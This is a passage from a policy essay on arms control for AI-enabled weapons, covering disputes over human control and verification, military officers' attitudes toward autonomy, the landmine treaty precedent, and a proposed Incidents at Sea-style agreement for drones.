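Russia and the United States argue that existing law is enough, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. This could be both a sincere legal view and a way to keep their options open. The law forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, but it does not specify how long a person must spend reviewing a target or what records to keep, details that verification would require.

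Organizational culture probably matters more after an arms control agreement is signed than before. In Legro's account of submarine warfare, Germany ordered its captains to obey the rules but had trained them to attack at every opportunity. Similarly, a government could agree to a rule on human control in good faith and still have officers who approve everything an AI system recommends.

Another disagreement is whether to proceed without the great powers. Singapore's delegate argued that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out. Supporters of going ahead can point to the 1997 mine treaty, which was negotiated outside the CCW. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and the recent departures show the limits of that approach, but most states still belong to the treaty. A similar treaty on AI weapons would bind the states least likely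 to use them first, though it might also influence what arms companies in those countries develop.

### Officers' interest in limits

Professional pride could lead officers to support some limits on AI for their own reasons. Command is central to an officer's career, and a machine that chooses targets or plans campaigns leaves officers less to command. Lushenko surveyed officers at American war colleges and found that they trusted fully autonomous systems less than those that shared control with people. In 2003, American commanders restricted the Patriot missile system because it was killing friendly aircrew, although no treaty required it.

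Officers are more likely to support limits on software that directs campaigns or attacks people than on software that runs air defenses or guides a drone's final approach. A general may want a person to approve each attack on a city but see no reason for one to approve each shot at an incoming missile.

Pride in command can also turn officers against outside rules. An officer who believes that commanders should decide may think this includes deciding how much to automate. The American phrase "appropriate levels" and Russia's insistence that states choose their own forms of control both protect this freedom. An officer can want human control and still object to a foreign inspector judging whether it was adequate.

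American officers disagreed over the campaign to ban anti-personnel mines. In 1996, 15 retired generals publicly urged a ban, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded coalition forces in the 1991 Gulf War. The serving Joint Chiefs opposed giving up the mines, and the United States stayed out of the treaty banning them. Retired officers are free to speak and would not have to fight without the weapon. Their support can help persuade the public, but it is weak evidence that the military will agree.

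Officers seem to have been most helpful when they negotiated rules for avoiding accidents. After years of collisions and mock attacks, the American and Soviet navies agreed in 1972 on how their ships and aircraft should operate near each other. Naval officers helped draft this accord, the Incidents at Sea Agreement, and met every year to discuss violations. The two navies had very different habits of command, but neither wanted to lose a ship by accident. The agreement also did not require either side to reveal how its weapons worked.

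A similar agreement for drones could require each side to announce exercises with autonomous weapons, keep its drones a set distance from the other's crewed ships, and call immediately if one strayed. Compliance would be easier to check than whether humans control the weapons, since each navy could see how close the other's drones came and whether anyone called. But the calls would help only if the other side answered, and China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. A commander who needs a party committee's permission to talk to a foreign officer may also respond too late to prevent a drone's mistake from leading to a fight.
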